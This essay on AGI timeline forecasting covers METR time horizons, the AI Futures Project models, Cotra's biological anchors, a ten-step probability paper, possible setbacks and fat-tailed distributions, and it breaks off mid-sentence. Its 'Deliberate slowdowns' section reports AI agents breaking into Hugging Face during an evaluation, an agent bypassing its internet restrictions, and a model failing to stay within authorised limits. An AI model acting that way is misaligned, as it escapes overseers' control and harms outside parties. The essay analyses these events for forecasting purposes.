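In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate gives almost no information about reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. Few employers would accept an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. METR agrees in its note that some tasks are only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more, but it can't measure a 99% horizon because that would require around 300 varied tasks at each length, with hardly any faulty ones.

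Theory gives a rough estimate of the 99% horizon. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would take. Its chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by one 50% horizon. Under this assumption, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or about 14 minutes for a model whose 50% horizon is 16 hours. Extending METR's logistic curve instead, with an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, gives about five minutes.

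Raising the required reliability from 50% to 99% adds six to eight doublings, more than lengthening the tasks from one month to three years. AI would complete three-year tasks at 99% reliability in 2031 if task length doubles every four months, and in late 2034 or 2035 if it doubles every seven. Accounting for the hundredfold shortfall on visual work moves these dates to 2033 and 2038–2039.

A forecaster can reach the late end of the range without expecting progress to slow, but only by combining a very long task, near-perfect reliability, a domain where models are weak and the slower doubling time. This combination may count some difficulties twice, since poor vision is one reason models are unreliable. It also assumes that employers would demand 99% success on a three-year project, a standard few people would meet. These adjustments make dates in the early 2030s easy to justify and dates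 near 2040 possible.

### Growth faster than exponential

The AI Futures Project lets the doubling time shrink, partly because longer tasks may eventually stop requiring new skills. A person who can run a one-year project already knows most of what a two-year project demands. The METR note supports a version of this argument. A true AGI could complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point.

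The group's first model, from April 2025, accompanied AI 2027, a scenario that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises. In the scenario, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. One version of the model made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The whole infinite series adds up to only 40 months:

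4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40

With a March 2026 start, the horizon would become infinite in July 2029. It would take 21 months to pass 2,000 hours and 24 months to pass 6,000, so the gap between those targets would shrink from six months to three.

In June 2025 titotal, the forum user who had also objected to the LEAP report, published a criticism of this model. titotal mainly objected that the curve reaches infinity within a fixed time almost regardless of where it starts, so measurements of current AI barely affect the forecast. In the example above, lowering the starting horizon from 16 hours to one minute would delay the date when AI can do year-long tasks by only about a year, compared with more than three years on an ordinary exponential. titotal also argued that the group had given too little theoretical or empirical support for the curve.

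Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted some of the mistakes, and the group corrected the model, which made its dates later. But he defended faster-than-exponential growth as plausible, partly by arguing that an AGI's horizon would be infinite. That argument is a good reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually, but it doesn't establish when. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity in a finite time. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders routinely test influential forecasting models in this way.

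In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that represents AI research as a loop. Researchers and computing power produce better software, better software lets AI do more of the coding, and the extra coding speeds up the next round of research. Once AI has taken over the coding, it also starts to improve on people's judgement about which experiments to run. The need for computing power to run experiments still limits the loop, however quickly AI writes the code. Isshiki's Japanese account of the change, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, lists power shortages, data centre delays and limited chip supply among the constraints in the new version. That version put the arrival of the automated coder in 2031.

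This model still depends heavily on how the difficulty of each doubling changes. According to the METR note, varying that parameter alone can move the date of the first automated coder to anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to determine the right value. A forecaster could therefore use the AI Futures Project's model, threshold and past measurements and still get a date anywhere in the 2028 to 2040 range, or up to ten years after it.

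The required horizon matters far less. In 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or eleven if it doubles every seven. If each doubling also takes 10% less time than the last, the change is only about three months at the faster pace.

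### Biological anchors

An older model had a similar weakness. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she took several reference points, or anchors, from biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ operations as a person grows up. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history might have performed about 10⁴¹.

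These two anchors differ by 17 powers of ten. If the computation that a developer could effectively afford grew tenfold every two years, the larger anchor would become affordable 34 years after the smaller. Cotra weighted each anchor and arrived at a median of around 2050, but most of the spread in the forecast came from uncertainty about how much computation is needed.

According to a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, the model's dates were too late mainly because it underestimated how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. A requirement that halves every two and a half years falls 16-fold in a decade, while one that halves every year falls about a thousandfold. Cotra relied on the only study available at the time, and its estimate of the rate turned out to be far too low.

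One participant in the discussion suspects a deeper problem. He argues that Cotra could have adjusted several inputs, and that social pressure to give a respectable date might have influenced her choices whatever the study had found. He notes that her later revision shortened the timeline through about five separate changes. There is no good way to test this suspicion, but it applies to any model with many uncertain inputs, including those that give early dates. Cotra has continued to err on the late side. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she judged that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative, with ten months of the year to go.

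### Whether the trend will slow down or speed up

The main argument for a slowdown is that money and chips are limited. AI companies have improved their models partly by using far more computing power each year, and their spending can't keep multiplying. A company that spent $1 billion a year on computing and quadrupled the amount every year would be spending about $1 trillion a year after five years. Better algorithms can make up for part of the shortfall, as Kwa and colleagues note. Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

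The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. A company could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of the company's computing power, by moving resources from elsewhere. Once the training takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as total computing power. The post therefore forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, and one of its projections returns to a seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026.

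If horizons doubled every three and a half months until then and every seven months afterwards, year-long tasks would arrive in mid-2029 instead of spring 2028, and three-year tasks in mid-2030 instead of autumn 2028. Even that seven-month doubling time is far shorter than the 20 months needed for 2040. METR's November results don't show a slowdown on tasks that a computer can check. The best 2026 evidence for a slowdown is the OpenAI data on real work that Naam cites, which covers only a few months at one company.

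The opposing argument is that AI will speed up its own development. METR's November study of Anthropic is the strongest evidence so far, although its estimate that the rate of progress had doubled is very uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The rate comes largely from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

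Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think any of them could explain why it had lasted.

If doubling the rate of progress cut the doubling time from four months to two, models would reach year-long tasks in May 2027 and three-year tasks in August. At the bottom of METR's range, they would reach year-long tasks in December 2027. These dates are illustrative, because the index isn't a time horizon and the four-month figure may already include some of the acceleration.

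A single jump in speed is also different from a loop, in which each new model raises the speed again. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a one-off jump and the rate otherwise staying the same. The case for continuing acceleration depends on three stronger models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

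Bottlenecks could greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. If half of all research time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, even instant coding would only double the pace. Another METR study from 2026, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, tested whether AI could produce research improvements by itself. Six models worked on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 in human labour. With up to $10,000 to spend on each run, GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

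Those gains are small, and at best the AI was better value than people only for budgets below $3,300. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, had made no real progress on the same task. The contest was also a hard test, because people had already found the easy improvements. An AI company would eventually face the same problem in its own research, and a feedback loop would last only if each new model could find the harder improvements that remained.

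## Which setbacks and which dangers a forecast assumes

The trend models in the last section assume that AI companies can keep working without interruption. A war, a strict new law or a shortage of chips could delay them by years. Some forecasters deliberately ignore such events when choosing a date and others account for them, so two people who agree about the technology can publish different years. Forecasters also have different dangers in mind. Someone who worries about cyberattacks needs to predict when AI will gain a different ability from the one that matters to someone who worries about unemployment.

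### Conditional and all-things-considered forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true. An all-things-considered forecast allows for everything the forecaster thinks might happen, including wars and new laws, and weights each possibility by its estimated likelihood.

In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who accepts every technical claim but expects governments or companies to slow development would therefore give a later date. AI Impacts made its question about every task conditional on science continuing without major disruption. That condition seems to exclude a world war, but perhaps not a law restricting AI.

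Sarma and colleagues give no date of their own. Their review for RAND largely assumes that investment, scaling and improvement will continue, though perhaps at varying rates. AI research has been through "winters" before, when progress stalled for years. Sarma and colleagues think a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or new regulation could cause another. A long stagnation would make the timing of AGI much less pressing, and they don't develop that scenario in detail.

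Ord attaches no condition to his median of 2038. Metaculus asks when a system will meet its criteria, so forecasters there have to allow for anything that could prevent it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has to do the same, although its date of 2050 assumes that most members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute also asked the panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary leaves out the answers, and readers can't tell from the date alone whether members expect a long wait because of the technology or because of setbacks.

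Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts because these are more useful to decision-makers. An official would learn more from seeing how the timeline changes under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements than from being told that an event has a 20% chance of happening, because that figure alone doesn't show whether a policy would change the chance.

### Removing a condition

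To turn a conditional forecast into an all-things-considered one, a forecaster lists scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping. She multiplies the probability of each scenario by the chance that AGI arrives in it by a given date, then adds up the results:

chance of AGI by the date = sum of (chance of each scenario × chance of AGI by the date in that scenario)

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if nothing impedes it, and a 10% chance after a major setback. She thinks a major setback is 30% likely, so the chance of avoiding one is 70%. Her overall chance of AGI by 2030 is

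(0.7 × 50%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 35% + 3% = 38%

Her median is now later than 2030, by an amount that depends on the rest of her distribution. Suppose her forecast without a setback has the same shape as Kokotajlo's from early 2026, which had a median of 2030 and reached 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. If the chance of AGI after a setback stayed at 10%, her overall chance would reach 50% in about 2034, when the chance without a setback reached 67%. If the world recovered enough to raise the chance after a setback to 25%, her overall chance would reach 50% in the second half of 2032. A 30% chance of a setback can therefore delay a median by two to four years, about as much as a typical change of definition.

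Publishing the separate numbers, rather than only the overall 38%, also lets readers substitute their own. Someone who accepted the 50% and the 10% but put the chance of a setback at only 10% would get 46% overall.

### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

In the much-discussed paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put numbers on possible setbacks. They multiply the chances of ten events that they think would all have to happen, and get a probability below 1%. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, which defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took this to require systems already deployed at scale by 2043. This excludes superhuman systems that cost too much for ordinary work, as well as cheap AI that can do only half of human work.

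| Step, assuming the earlier ones succeed | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
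| Early AGIs do not cause a delay themselves | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 if the world is on course for AGI, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past that year, which together make a 30% chance of derailment. They allow 5% for natural pandemics and 5% for engineered ones. They also assume that a depression has roughly a 10% chance of happening over 20 years and that half of depressions would cause a long enough delay.

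The 30% for regulation is closer to a guess. They cite as precedents nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s, which societies have held back for safety or cultural reasons. They also expect pressure to regulate to grow as people begin to fear for their jobs. The 10% for early AGIs covers the odd possibility that these systems would act to slow AI progress or persuade people to do so.

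The five setbacks account for much less of the paper's pessimism than the five steps listed before them. Multiplying the last five rows gives a 38% chance of no derailment (the match with the earlier example is a coincidence), while multiplying the first five gives about 1.1%. Someone who gave those first five steps a combined 50% chance and kept all the paper's setbacks would get 19%.

The setback figures also cover about 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI to arrive near the end of that period if it arrives at all, so even a short delay could make it miss the deadline. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to use substantially lower estimates of the chances of derailment. If the combined risk were spread evenly over 20 years, the chance of avoiding derailment would be 78% over five years and 61% over ten. The risk probably wouldn't be even, because they expect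 both war and regulation to become more likely as AGI approaches.

### Whether multiplying the steps is fair

Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps tends to produce a small number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this problem themselves, citing Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of the Republican presidential nomination as a warning. Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance by treating the race as six stages with even odds at each. But a candidate who had survived the first five would have been stronger than Silver assumed, with a better than even chance at the sixth.

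The same thing could happen with AGI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI greatly speeds up research, and that each of the first five steps would then have a 90% chance of success. All five would succeed in 59% of those cases. Even if the paper's 1.1% is right in all other cases, the overall chance is about 7%, more than six times the paper's figure. Success at the early steps would be evidence that research had sped up, so the later percentages should rise.

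In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic whom the authors call Paul made the related objection that unexpected success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, very efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and very capable AI can make do with worse robots. He compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of them to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 when the true chance is 1 in 2.

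The authors replied that each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and that they had already raised some figures for this reason. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than we do today. Multiplying probabilities that are truly conditional is mathematically correct. They also applied the method to 2100 and got 41%, so it doesn't always give tiny numbers.

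Paul also objected that a war makes AGI harder to build but not impossible, so it seemed wrong to multiply by the chance of avoiding one. The authors answered that their 70% is the chance that war doesn't delay AGI beyond 2043, and that they expect most wars wouldn't delay it that long. Paul then interpreted the figure as the chance of AGI after taking war into account, divided by the chance before. In that case, he said, the list should also include considerations that make AGI arrive sooner.

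The authors have the stronger argument about war. Their definition of derailment makes the multiplication valid, and the summing rule gives the same result if AGI has no chance of meeting the deadline after a derailment. Paul's objection is much stronger against the first five steps, where success in one area can replace success in another. Both sides thought they disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve itself. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed supports Paul's view on that question, at least for software.

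The overall probability is also very sensitive to small errors. If every step were ten percentage points more likely, capped at 100%, it would rise almost sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.3%, which is still low, as the authors point out. To get a high probability, a reader has to reject several of the technical estimates, above all the 16% for running costs.

### Deliberate slowdowns

In 2026 AI companies interrupted their own training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the period, says the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and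 security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the pause covered other training, testing and use of the company's most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

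None of these accounts estimates a delay to AGI. A pause of a few weeks probably matters very little. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that top-expert AI would arrive during the next presidential term, which averages about 0.7 percentage points per month. If every company stopped for a month, his probability of arrival by a given date in that term would fall by only about that much. When a single company pauses, its competitors can carry on.

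A coordinated slowdown could last much longer. Dario Amodei called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace their work, but President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Nobody can estimate the delay until someone proposes how long a slowdown would last and who would have to take part. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast after these events but left out deliberate slowdowns, so readers have to make their own allowance for them.

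OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. This delayed public access to a system that already existed, so it would affect a forecast of widespread use but not necessarily a forecast of what the best system can do.

### Chips, power and money

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count sufficient supplies of chips and electricity among the requirements for AGI, separately from the setbacks. They estimate a 51% chance that factories can make enough chips and a 57% chance that utilities can provide enough power. Their estimate for both together is 46%, well above the 29% that multiplying the two would give, because both depend on how much computing power AGI needs. If it needs little, chips and power are both likely to be sufficient.

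Their main concern is construction time. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, a gas or coal power station about four, and a nuclear plant about ten. Carmakers lost about 11 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue in 2021 alone because of the chip shortage that began in 2020. Companies had a strong incentive to end the shortage quickly, but it was still affecting carmakers in 2023.

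Even so, the supply of AI chips has grown faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They put Nvidia's annual data centre revenue at about $16 billion in early 2023 and described growth of 50% a year as "blistering". At that rate it would have reached roughly $65 billion by mid-2026. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports data centre revenue of $89 billion in one quarter, equivalent to about $356 billion a year. Some of the increase must come from higher prices, and sales figures don't show whether there will be enough power to run the chips. But 46% now looks low for this step, at least if AI needs no more computing power than they assumed.

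Supply shortages could still slow growth over the next few years. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model already allows for limited power and chip supply, so a forecaster who adjusted its dates again for the same shortages would count them twice. The paper's supply estimate covers processors and electricity, but AI servers also need memory chips, and a shortage of those could delay new data centres even if there were enough processors.

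AI developers could run out of money before they reach AGI. In his essay for Forethought, Ord imagines that by 2035 a bubble might have burst and ruined the companies that expanded too quickly, leaving different ones in the lead. He doesn't estimate how likely this is or how long it would delay AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that American patent applications fell by more than 40% during the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, although inventors were still productive in the 1930s. They put the chance of derailment by a severe depression across the whole economy at 5%. Investors could abandon AI without such a depression, so the risk of a funding collapse is probably higher than 5%. But a crash in AI shares alone might cause only a short delay, because new owners could still use the data centres and the research.

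### War over Taiwan

Most of the risk of war in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which had 92% of the world's most advanced chip production in 2019. The chairman of TSMC, the main manufacturer, has said that its factories could not operate after an invasion, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers and engineers abroad. Even a quick, bloodless invasion could therefore stop production. Other manufacturers would have little spare capacity, and moving a chip design to a different factory is slow.

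In 2021 six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance that fighting between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the risk stays constant, this becomes 36% over 15 years. In May 2023 Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance of an invasion by 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite TSMC's share price, about 13 times its annual earnings per share, as evidence of a lower risk. Investors would hardly have paid that much if they had thought an invasion was likely soon.

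Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the delay to last years but give no central estimate, only the 75% chance that a severe war would push AGI past 2042. Ord also mentions an invasion by 2035 without saying how long it would delay AI. The length would depend heavily on how close researchers were to AGI when the invasion happened. AI companies outside Taiwan would keep the chips they already had, so an invasion in 2028 would delay AGI much less if researchers were a few months away than if they still needed ten times as much computing power.

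### Choosing a threshold by its danger

The assumptions so far affect when a forecaster expects her chosen threshold to be reached, but the danger she wants to prepare for should affect which threshold she chooses. Ord chooses dramatic changes to the world because they would probably disrupt any plans that had not produced results by then. Participants in an expert discussion, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), thought definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to watch for systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes.

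| Danger | What AI would need to do | What it could lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber or biological misuse | Give expert-level help in one field, perhaps only once | Broad ability, low running costs, a robot body |
| Runaway AI research | Do most of the work of an AI company's researchers | Skill in most other jobs |
| Loss of control | Pursue goals for a long time and get around human safeguards | Low running costs, use throughout the economy |
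| Mass unemployment | Do many jobs reliably, for less than people cost | Skill beyond that of ordinary workers |

Cyber misuse is the clearest case of a danger that can come before AGI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to be able to run a shop or remember last year's work. A system could also be dangerous in biology and still score badly on most of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*. The cost limit in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI matters less here too. An employer would care about it, but a government planning a cyberattack might pay ten times as much.

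Automated AI research could also come first. A company might have a system that did nearly all of its research but was useless for nursing or plumbing. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research, or if it completes several-week software projects without help. Planners can watch for either sign without settling on a definition of AGI.

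Loss of control is harder to tie to a particular level of ability, because that level depends on how good people's safeguards are. Long periods of independent work by AI probably make it more likely, but a careful company might safely contain a stronger system than one that might escape from a careless company. A forecast that dates only the AI's abilities therefore leaves out the safeguards, which also affect this danger.

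Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that the fundamental problems of AI safety will not become pressing within twenty years, but their estimate can't support this because its threshold doesn't match one of the dangers. They distinguish AI that threatens humanity by doing something exceptional once, such as designing a virus, from AI that does so by taking over ordinary tasks in bulk, and they interpret the contest as being about the second. They say themselves that running costs and breadth are irrelevant to the first, and an expensive superhuman system could exist long before 2043 without meeting their definition.

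The danger also determines which setbacks matter. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that doing a tenth of the world's commercial work would take about 250 million devices, each doing roughly the work of one person at a time. A chip shortage could therefore postpone mass unemployment for many years. It would protect much less against misuse, which might require only one copy of the system. Limits on public release would also slow job losses, but an AI company could keep using the system in its own research.

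In its next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute applied conditional forecasting to dangers. For many questions, it asked the panel to estimate risks under specific scenarios of AI progress, so that it could partly isolate the extra risk from rapid near-term progress. It also asked how likely a major government is to restrict the release of an AI model. If rapid progress leads governments to impose such restrictions, a forecaster who combines scenarios should give restrictions a higher probability in the scenarios where AI advances fastest.

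## How to state a forecast with a long late tail

Most AGI forecasts extend a few years before the median and decades or more after it. To report the late tail properly, a forecaster has to know how quickly the probability she gives to very late dates shrinks.

### Wide, skewed and fat-tailed

People use these three words loosely for any forecast that stretches far into the future, but they describe different shapes.

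A forecast can be wide without being skewed or having a late tail. If a forecaster is certain AGI will arrive within the next 100 years and thinks each year is equally likely, her 80% interval covers 80 years, and her median of 50 years is exactly in the middle of it.

Another forecaster gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already. That yearly chance is the hazard rate, and a constant hazard rate produces an exponential curve. His forecast is skewed, with a median of 4 years, a 10th percentile of about 7 months and a 90th percentile of about 13 years, but its tail is thin. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived halves every four years, so after a century it is about one in 34 million.

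In a fat-tailed forecast, the chance of very late dates shrinks more slowly than that, usually because the hazard rate falls over time. The forecasts differ in how the remaining wait changes as years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. Fifty such years would cut the first forecaster's median wait from 50 years to 25. The second would still expect to wait four years, however long he had waited. With a falling hazard rate, the remaining wait gets longer.

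### Why the dates lean late

Forecasts of AGI have a long late tail partly because AGI can't arrive before today, and partly because delays tend to compound. Suppose a forecaster's central estimate is four years, but the amount of research needed, the speed of that research and the obstacles to it could each halve or double the wait, independently and with even odds. There is a one in eight chance that all three go well and AGI takes six months, and the same chance that all three go badly and it takes 32 years. The average wait is 7.8 years, nearly twice the central estimate.

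Nobody knows how hard it is to build AGI. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Toby Ord describes how AI researchers moved from recognising handwritten digits to recognising objects in colour photographs. Each time, systems went from a few per cent to nearly full marks. They made the same jump on a competition mathematics exam between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Researchers can often predict when systems will master the current test, but not how many more tests will follow before AGI. Ord used to feel that there was about one to go, and now thinks there could be ten. If each takes one to three years, the wait is anywhere from one year to 30.

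He gives mathematics as an example. AI systems have begun to prove theorems that matter to mathematicians, and they may soon become very good at proving them. They might then be poor at choosing which questions are worth asking, and after that at inventing new branches of the subject, or they might gain those abilities within a year.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, accepted that such arguments could push the date to 2030 or 2035 but found 2040 or 2045 hard to believe. He said that even on conservative projections, developers would have 10,000 times as much computing power by 2040. Ord found the later dates easier to believe. Part of the recent growth in computing power came from switching existing chip production from products such as phones to AI, which can continue only until all of that production has been switched. He expects growth to slow around 2030, when companies will have to build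 new factories instead.

### Testing a curve on published forecasts

A wait that is the product of many independent factors roughly follows a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical in ratios. If there is a 10% chance that the wait is less than a quarter of the median, there is also a 10% chance that it is more than four times the median. A forecaster's 10th percentile and median therefore determine what the 90th percentile should be, and readers can compare that with the one she gave.

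The table does this for Kokotajlo's forecast of top-expert AI and Ord's forecast of transformative AI, counting years from the date of each forecast. It also shows the 90th percentile that a constant hazard rate would give for the same median.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90th with constant hazard | 90th on a lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 1 | 4 | 25 | 13 | 16 |
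| Ord, 2026 | 3 | 12 | 100 | 40 | 48 |
| Kokotajlo, by mid-2026 | 0.75 | 4 | 14 | 13 | 21 |

In the first two rows, the late dates are much later than either curve predicts. These two forecasts are more skewed toward late dates than even the lognormal curve, which already has a fat tail.

However, Kokotajlo's result is very sensitive to the earliest number. If his 10th percentile had been eight months instead of a year, the lognormal curve would have given a 90th percentile of 24 years, almost exactly his own figure. Ord's forecast is less sensitive. In the interview he hesitated between two years and three for his early date, but even two years would give a 90th percentile of only 72 years.

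The shape of a forecast can change quickly. The third row gives Kokotajlo's newer figures, which 80,000 Hours reports and Ord quoted from memory. Kokotajlo's median wait is still four years, but his 90th percentile has fallen from 25 years to 14, and all three numbers are close to those for a constant hazard rate. If Ord remembered correctly, Kokotajlo's forecast no longer has an unusually fat tail.

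Scott Alexander's estimates are just as varied. On Astral Codex Ten, he gives 25%, 50% and 75% points for how long after AGI three milestones would arrive. For AI smarter than the top geniuses, they are 1, 4 and 10 years, whereas a lognormal curve with the same first two points would put the last at 16. For AI able to produce a century of technological progress in a year, they are 2, 10 and 50 years, which fits a lognormal curve exactly. For the point after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, they are 3, 10 and 50 years, whereas the curve would put the last at about 33. He calls this last set a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others".

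Forecasters also tend to give round numbers, and you can't prove that a tail is fat from three round numbers. Fatness depends on how probability is distributed beyond the 90th percentile, where hardly anyone publishes a figure.

### How an uncertain hazard rate makes a tail fat

A falling hazard rate doesn't require progress to slow down. It is enough that the forecaster doesn't know how hard the problem is.

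Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is fairly easy, with a 30% chance of arriving in any given year, and a 50% chance that it is hard, with a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. Her forecast for the first year is 16.5%. After ten years, AGI hasn't arrived. The chance of this was 3% if AGI is easy and 74% if it is hard, so she now gives only about a 4% chance that it is easy. Her forecast for the following year has fallen to 4%, although neither of the yearly rates has changed.

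Ord reasons this way about scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more computing power and data. He says that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by 2030 or 2035, that would suggest AGI also needs research breakthroughs.

With only two possible rates, the tail eventually shrinks exponentially at the slower one. To get a truly fat tail, the forecaster has to consider rates all the way down towards zero. The gamma distribution is a convenient way to do this. It gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to

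λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

where a and b are positive numbers that set the shape and scale. At a known rate λ, the chance that AGI has not arrived after t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying this by the weight only changes e^(−bλ) to e^(−(b+t)λ), so waiting t years has the same effect as replacing b with b + t. Averaging over all the rates gives

chance of no AGI after t years = (b / (b + t))^a

The average hazard rate starts at a/b and falls to a/(b + t).

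Two of Kokotajlo's percentiles from early 2026 determine a and b. They put the chance of no AGI at 50% after 4 years and 10% after 25, which gives a ≈ 1.48 and b ≈ 6.7 years. With these values, the chance that AGI takes more than a century is 1.7%, or about one in 60. The lognormal curve through his two earlier percentiles gives about one in 700, and a constant hazard rate gives one in 34 million, as before.

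The mean wait on the fitted curve is b/(a − 1), or about 14 years, compared with a median of 4, because a few extremely long waits pull the mean up. The same calculation for Ord's median and 90th percentile gives a mean of nearly 190 years. If his 90th percentile were 108 years instead of 100, the mean would be infinite. Nobody would notice such a small change in a judgement about the next century, so a mean or "expected" date is almost useless for describing a forecast like this.

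On Kokotajlo's fitted curve, the median remaining wait after t years without AGI is about 0.6 × (6.7 + t) years, which is 4 years at the start and 10 years after a decade. A forecaster who in 2026 expected AGI in 2030 could therefore say in 2036 that she expected it in 2046 without having changed her theory. The later date would look like an excuse, even though her original forecast implied it. In practice, she would also learn a great deal during those ten years from the systems that companies released.

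Kokotajlo's probabilities of top-expert AI arriving in each presidential term can be used to check the curve, because they weren't used to fit it. His distribution gave a 63% chance by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037, and the curve gives 65% and 76%. But the curve is too high for early dates, giving 41% by January 2029, where he gave 28%, and 19% in the first year, where he gave 10%.

The curve fails there because its hazard rate can only fall. The percentiles show roughly what the rate has to do instead.

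| Average yearly chance of arrival, if not already here | Up to the 10th percentile | From the 10th percentile to the median | From the median to the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 10% | 18% | 7% |
| Kokotajlo, by mid-2026 | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Ord, 2026 | 3% | 6% | 2% |

In each case the rate rises and then falls, though in the mid-2026 figures it barely changes. The rise makes sense if AI companies are still some way from the goal but getting closer, with more chips and more help from AI every year. The fall makes sense because a long wait would be evidence that the problem is hard. A forecaster can publish her percentiles and let readers draw a smooth line between them, so she doesn't need a formula that produces both the rise and the fall.

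### Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors

The gamma formula is closely related to a much older one. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how likely an event is on the next trial if nobody knows its underlying chance. If every chance from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible at first, and the event has failed to happen n times in a row, its chance on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The chance that it also fails to happen in the following m trials is

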